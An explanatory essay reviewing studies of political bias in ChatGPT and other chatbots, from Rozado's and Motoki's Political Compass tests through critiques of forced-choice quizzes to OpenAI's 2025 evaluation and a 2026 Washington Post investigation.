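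In *More human than human*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023) gave a model the 62 Political Compass statements 100 times, in random order, and had it answer as itself, as an average Democrat and as an average Republican. They compared the three sets of answers with each other, so they did not need the quiz's secret scoring. The model's own answers had a correlation of 0.96 with its Democrat answers, where 1 is perfect agreement, and −0.12 with its Republican ones. In similar tests for Brazil and Britain, its own answers closely matched those it gave as a supporter of Lula and of the Labour Party, respectively.

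The comparison depends on how well the model can imitate a Democrat or a Republican. Motoki and colleagues checked this by asking it to answer as members of various professions. Its answers as a member of the military were closer to those it gave as a Democrat than to those it gave as a Republican, although the American military leans Republican. They counted this as further evidence of bias, but it could equally mean that the model was bad at playing roles. In that case, its answers as a Democrat and as a Republican would be a doubtful basis for comparison too.

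### The objection to forced choice

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, criticized the Motoki study in August 2023 in *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* They pointed out that it had tested text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, not ChatGPT. The study had also used a single prompt to request the model's own choice, a Democrat's and a Republican's. In an update, Narayanan and Kapoor added findings by Colin Fraser, who had swapped the order of the two parties in that prompt. The model's own answers then matched the Republican ones most of the time.

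These faults do not affect Rozado's work, because he used ChatGPT itself and did not ask it to play roles, but Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to forced choice does. They asked ChatGPT for its opinion on the same 62 statements without making it pick an option. With GPT-4, the better of the two models then behind ChatGPT, it declined to give an opinion on 52. With GPT-3.5, which most people used because it was free, it declined on 33. When they required a multiple-choice answer, both models answered directly about 80% of the time. Forced choice had thus produced many opinions that ChatGPT would otherwise have withheld. They argued that because few users talk to a chatbot in this way, such answers reveal little about whether it nudges people in ordinary conversation.

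However, their refusal rates are poor evidence of how often ChatGPT refused to answer in December 2022. OpenAI said in February 2023 that the people who tune ChatGPT teach it not to give opinions on controversial political questions, and the company had updated the model several times by August.

Röttger and colleagues tested the objection in a series of experiments. They first found 12 papers that had given the Political Compass to language models, 10 of which had used forced choice. The earliest was by Hartmann and colleagues, but a footnote traces Rozado's paper to his December 2022 blog post, which predates Hartmann's paper. Röttger and colleagues then gave the test's 62 statements to ten models, including two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and changed one thing at a time.

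Röttger and colleagues began by listing the quiz's four answers without telling the models to choose one. Three of the four GPT models never picked an answer, and the fourth did so once. Even the most compliant model, from the French company Mistral, failed to choose on about a quarter of the statements. The researchers read 100 of the replies that did not fit the quiz. The model argued for both sides in 63 of them and refused to answer in only 6. The Political Compass cannot record an even-handed reply, even though this is the kind Rozado wanted chatbots to give.

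Next they added instructions to choose an answer, ending with a prompt in which the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die if the model did not. GPT-3.5 then gave a usable answer at least 80% of the time, so its answers could be charted, but only with such instructions. GPT-4 still hardly ever gave a usable answer.

The third experiment changed a few words in the question before each statement, for example from "What is your opinion" to "What is your view". Both charted models, GPT-3.5 and one of Mistral's, stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten wordings but moved a long way within it. GPT-3.5 went from −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social axis to −3.2 and −4.4, a distance of about three points. The models were set to give their most likely answer each time, so randomness did not cause the movement. If Rozado worded his prompts differently in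 his two December rounds, that alone could have moved ChatGPT noticeably on the chart.

Finally, they dropped the four options and asked the two models to write, for instance, a blog post taking a clear stance on each statement. GPT-3.5 changed sides on 19 of the 62 statements and Mistral's model on 23. Most changes on economic statements went to the right, and most on social statements went towards the libertarian end. Every one of these changes was from agreeing to disagreeing, so they don't necessarily show that forced choice exaggerates the economic lean. A general habit of disagreeing when writing at length could produce the move to the right without any change in politics, if agreeing with those economic statements happens to count as left-wing.

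Röttger and colleagues concluded that researchers should test models the way people use them, vary the wording, and limit their claims to the setting they tested. By that standard, Rozado could claim that ChatGPT gave left-leaning answers when he made it choose from a list of answers, but not that it was left-leaning in general.

### Rozado's reply

Rozado had already conceded some of this in *The Political Biases of ChatGPT*, where he wrote that political orientation is hard to define, that the quizzes might not measure it reliably, and that they might miss views outside the mainstream. He did not list forced choice among the limitations.

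Rozado answered Röttger and colleagues in *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), for which he gave 11 quizzes to 24 conversational models. He accepted the complaint about forced choice and recommended that future studies look at longer, open-ended replies. He rejected the comparison with a spinning arrow because his results kept leaning the same way across retakes, models and quizzes. The typical variation between retakes was only about 8% of a model's score, even though he varied the wording around the questions.

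The two findings about wording do not really conflict. Röttger and colleagues used one wording for all 62 statements and then changed it for all of them, so any effect on the answers could add up. Rozado picked a wording at random for each question, so the effects would largely cancel out within a single quiz. His method gives a steadier average, but it can't show how far one consistent wording would move the result. The two studies agree on the direction of the lean, since both models that Röttger and colleagues charted stayed on the left throughout.

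Rozado tried to get beyond forced choice in a report he announced in January 2025. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, combined three quizzes with three measures based on text that the models wrote freely. He asked each model for thousands of policy recommendations and comments on public figures, and examined them as follows:

- He counted phrases typical of one party in the US Congress, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "balanced budget" for Republicans, using 1,000 phrases for each party.
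- He had another model, GPT-4o mini, label the policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning.
- He had GPT-4o mini rate how positively each model wrote about 290 politicians, judges and journalists.

On average, the conversational models leaned left on all of these measures as well as on the quizzes. This is the best answer to the forced-choice objection, because these measures, unlike the quizzes, did not require the models to pick a side.

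The new measures have their own weaknesses. Rozado tested the phrase count on a million news articles and found that it matched existing ratings of the outlets' politics well, with a correlation of 0.80. But he suggested that some Democratic phrases, such as "health insurance", may be more common in everyday English, which would make almost any text look slightly Democratic. The other two measures depend on judgements by GPT-4o mini, itself a conversational model from OpenAI. If it shares the lean, it may classify a left-leaning proposal as centrist and understate the lean, or make other errors. The three measures are also not fully independent, because they all use the same generated text.

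### What later work says about the cause

In December 2022 Rozado offered the training corpus and the human raters as explanations for ChatGPT's political lean. The five base models he tested for his 2024 study scored near the center, which seems to count against the corpus explanation.

The base models' central scores are weak evidence of balanced views, because they could also come from having no consistent views at all. The models gave no usable answer 42% of the time, and when Rozado checked a sample of their replies himself, he agreed with the software's reading of them only 56% of the time. He also filled in the quizzes at random for comparison, and the random answers scored about the same as the base models.

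The 2025 report avoided part of this problem, since a base model can continue text more easily than it can take a quiz. On the three text measures, Rozado found that base models leaned slightly left, but much less than conversational models. On the quizzes, base models again scored near the centre, which he attributed to their incoherent answers.

This slightly supports the corpus explanation, since some lean seems to be present before tuning, but it also suggests that much of the lean appears during tuning. However, base models produce muddled text, which can hide a lean as well as create noise. In 2024 Rozado also raised the possibility that the corpus is the cause, because a model might absorb a slant from it that shows only once tuning, even politically neutral tuning, has taught the model to answer questions coherently.

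The idea that human raters caused the lean remains a guess, since none of Rozado's studies separates the effect of their ratings from the rest of tuning. He has shown that tuning can move a model's politics cheaply. Besides RightWingGPT, he made a left-wing model and a moderate one, and each scored roughly where he intended. This shows that a developer can give a model a political lean on purpose, but not that OpenAI did, and Rozado warned against reading the results as evidence of deliberate bias. He thought that raters' instructions or prevailing cultural norms might have tilted the models unintentionally. Other developers might also have copied the lean by training on text from ChatGPT. Rozado doubted that this could account for all 24 models, and it could not explain how ChatGPT itself acquired the lean.

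### Measurements in 2025 and 2026

Rozado's December retest raised the question of whether ChatGPT's politics change between versions, but he had too few runs to answer it. Yifei Liu, Yuang Panwang and Chao Gu later studied the question with far more data, in a paper that PsyPost summarised. They put the Political Compass questions to several ChatGPT models more than 3,000 times each, according to Desmarais (2025) in *ChatGPT may be shifting ‘rightward’ in political bias, study finds*. The models remained left-libertarian but had moved significantly to the right over time. Gizmodo reported that GPT-3.5 had moved more than GPT-4.

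Repetition on this scale makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it does not remove the problem of forced choice, since asking a question thousands of times in the same format repeats any error the format causes. Liu and colleagues suggested that changes in the training data, updates to the models or interactions with users might be responsible. Interactions with users could be responsible only if the developer used them to train the model further, because a released model does not otherwise learn from its conversations.

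*Changing Tunes* (2026) followed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for 36 weeks, asking them 200 questions drawn from real changes in regulation. The answers were mostly neutral but drifted slightly to the right, and the drift often coincided with new releases. So it was reasonable for Rozado to suspect in December 2022 that an update had shifted ChatGPT's answers.

Researchers still use the quizzes, partly because they are easy to repeat and compare. Brookings gave seven chatbots the Political Compass and Pew's quiz, but called the quizzes an imperfect proxy. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) justifies using the Political Compass by citing Rozado's finding that different quizzes point in the same direction. It limits its conclusions to positions on the Political Compass.

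OpenAI sided with the critics in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025), objecting that multiple-choice tests such as the Political Compass cover little of what people do with ChatGPT. It wrote roughly 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. Another model, GPT-5 thinking, graded the replies from 0 to 1 for five faults, including stating political opinions as ChatGPT's own, covering only one side, and refusing to engage without good reason.

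OpenAI found little bias on neutral questions and a moderate amount on charged ones. Charged liberal questions had the strongest effect. Its GPT-5 models scored about 30% better than their predecessors. OpenAI estimated from a sample of real traffic that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies showed any sign of political bias.

That last figure is a low share of all replies, but most of what people ask ChatGPT has nothing to do with politics, so the share among political replies could still be substantial. OpenAI also set the standard, tested its own products and used its own model as the judge. A fault in either direction can produce a high score, so the results do not show whether ChatGPT leans left.

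The Washington Post published a less favourable result in June 2026. Its reporter Kevin Schaul used political questions designed by researchers, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%. Grok and Arya, a chatbot that the social network Gab presents as conservative, also leaned left more often than right.

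The Post's 80% and OpenAI's 0.01% do not directly contradict each other, because the Post tested GPT-5.5, a later model than the ones OpenAI had graded, and asked only about contested subjects. The Post's figure is still hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that its models stay close to objective on neutral questions, because OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage in its own test unless the evidence favours one side.

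Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of the Post's cases. Two earlier versions of Gemini had ranked as the most left-leaning of the 20 conversational models Rozado compared in early 2025.
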